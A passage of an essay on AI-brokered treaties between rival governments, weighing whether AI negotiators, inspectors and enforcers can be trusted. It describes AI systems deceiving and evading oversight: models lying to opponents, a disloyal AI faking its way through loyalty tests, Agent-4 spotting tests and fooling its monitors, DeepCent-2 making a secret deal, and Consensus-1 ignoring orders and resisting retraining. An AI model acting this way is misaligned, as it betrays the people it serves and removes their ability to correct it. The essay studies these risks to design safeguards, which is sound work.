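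Two other results matter more for a treaty. The models did what they had announced about 70% of the time. Claude did so in 84% of cases when little was at risk, but usually went further than it had announced once the crisis turned nuclear, so its good record on small promises was poor evidence that it would keep large ones. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in open-ended games but used them in every game with a deadline. A government losing a race to superintelligence may feel that it faces a deadline too.

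### Games with visible code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can understand an opponent's program. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated version of the racing game and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when the researchers replaced every meaningful name in the code with gibberish.

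That is impressive for an older, fairly small model, but a treaty might need a better one. An AI that caught 88% of cheats would fall just short of the 89% needed to deter cheating in the simple game with a prize of 20. A real cheat would also try to make its program misleading, whereas most of these strategies were written for research on cooperation.

The researchers then had copies of the Chinese model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Before each of ten rounds, a copy could read its opponent's previous program and revise its own. The researchers told some copies to score as many points as possible, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to deceive when it helped. Only the deceivers made much use of feints, but they did not do substantially better than their opponents. In a simulation of which types would spread over time, either honest or deceptive players could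 take over the repeated racing game. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the players told only to score points took over.

Glass replaced the code with short documents in plain English, each setting out a strategy. Nine strategies took turns dividing a sum of money. The divider could read the other strategy's document before choosing to share the money equally or take everything. Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and worked out what the divider would do. The strategy that shared only with those that would share with it scored best, and the one that always took everything came last. Receiving a share was worth about five times what sharing cost, so a strategy benefited from having a document that others could recognise as cooperative.

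AI companies publish rules for their models in plain English, which is much easier to compare than code. But the judge in Glass's game always applied each document faithfully, so players could not depart from what they had written. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner likewise assumed that each player saw the program its opponent really used. These experiments show that language models can understand a rival's stated policy and respond to it sensibly, but not whether the policy is sincere.

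None of the experiments tests loyalty directly. The researchers gave each model a side and measured how well that side did. When a model lied, it usually lied to its opponent, as its government might have wanted. An experiment closer to DeepCent-2's case would give a negotiator a hidden goal, let the other side offer to satisfy it, and test whether the people the negotiator represented noticed.

### Whose side is the negotiator on?

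The main objection to AI-brokered treaties is that a government cannot tell whether its negotiator serves it. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, Washington and Beijing have very similar evidence about their AIs. Each government has an AI that gives excellent advice and has passed its tests, but AIs did much of the testing, and the experts cannot fully follow their work. Readers learn only from the narration that Washington is right to trust its AI and Beijing is wrong.

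Passing a test proves little if a disloyal AI would pass too. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its AI is loyal. A loyal AI would certainly pass the test, and a disloyal one would pass 90% of the time by faking. After a pass, the chance that the AI is loyal rises only to about 53%. Testing could also become less reliable as AI improves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes ways oversight could get worse, drawing on 25 expert interviews.

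Lie detectors might not help either. The AI Futures Project considers whether American officials could take a lie detector test to convince China that DeepCent-2 had betrayed it. China would not trust a detector built by American AIs. If Chinese AIs built the detector, they could rig it to make the Americans look like liars.

Human negotiators can be disloyal too, and governments manage this risk by limiting what any one person can do. An ambassador has a family and a career at home, reports to a ministry that knows the subject, and does not run the ministry's computers. DeepCent-2 negotiates for China, advises its leaders and guards the data centres where they test it. A government could avoid much of the risk by never giving one AI all these roles, although this would be hard if a rival gained an advantage by combining them.

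### Smaller jobs for AIs

Governments might still trust narrower systems with parts of the work if they tested those systems thoroughly or built them together. The safeguards would depend on the job.

| Job | What a disloyal AI could do | What could limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Slant its advice | Several advisers from different developers, and people who check their arguments |
| Bargain | Give away too much or make a secret deal | Fixed limits on offers, and human approval of each one |
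| Inspect | Report a false verdict | Tests with planted violations, and a second inspector from the other country |
| Enforce | Use its powers for its own ends | Narrow powers, and an off-switch that it does not control |

Using more than one adviser has some value even if none can be fully trusted. Elara-3 and Agent-4 tested each other, and the results, though ambiguous, gave the president enough reason to shut down the right one.

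Limits on bargaining are easier to enforce from outside the AI. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), nine language models competed with simpler negotiators, some of which followed fixed rules, in a simulated market. Separate software checked that every offer was legal. A government could use such software to stop an AI from offering more than its leaders had authorised. The software would not catch a secret deal like DeepCent-2's, which was made outside the official talks.

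Inspection is probably the most promising job for an AI. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI trusted by both sides could examine another country's model and reveal only the result. It could work inside a sealed computer, read code and records that the operator would never show to a foreigner, report "compliant", "not compliant" or "unclear", and then be erased. Weapons laboratories designed similar information barriers for inspecting warheads, but an AI could also handle questions that need judgement, such as whether a research project was really about medicine.

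Both countries could test the inspector by hiding known violations in real records. An inspector that missed 5% of violations would have less than a 5% chance of finding all 60 planted ones. However, a capable AI might notice which cases were tests, as Agent-4 does in AI 2027 because the tests are shorter and simpler than its daily work. A weaker inspector would be less likely to scheme, but a smarter AI could fool it, as Agent-4 fools the Agent-3 copies that monitor it. AI inspectors therefore look most useful early on, while the systems they check are not much more capable than they are.

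If each country supplied its own inspector, both would have to be wrong for a violation to escape notice. Simulation results from Duclaux and colleagues suggest also telling the two inspectors as little as possible about each other.

Enforcement is the hardest job to make safe. A modest approach is to train ordinary models to refuse work that breaks the treaty, such as helping with a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart think this is probably feasible for current AIs after a few years of serious research, but warn that it may be as hard as alignment in general for much more capable ones. A model that only refuses also has far less power than Consensus-1, which can find hidden data centres and fight a government that breaks the deal.

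Consensus-1 ignores later orders and resists retraining, because neither country could rely on it if the other could change it. This also means nobody can correct a mistake in its design. A treaty could instead let the two governments change or shut down the AI that enforces it, but only if both agreed. Either could still block a repair that the other thought urgent, but people would at least have a way to undo what their AIs had negotiated.
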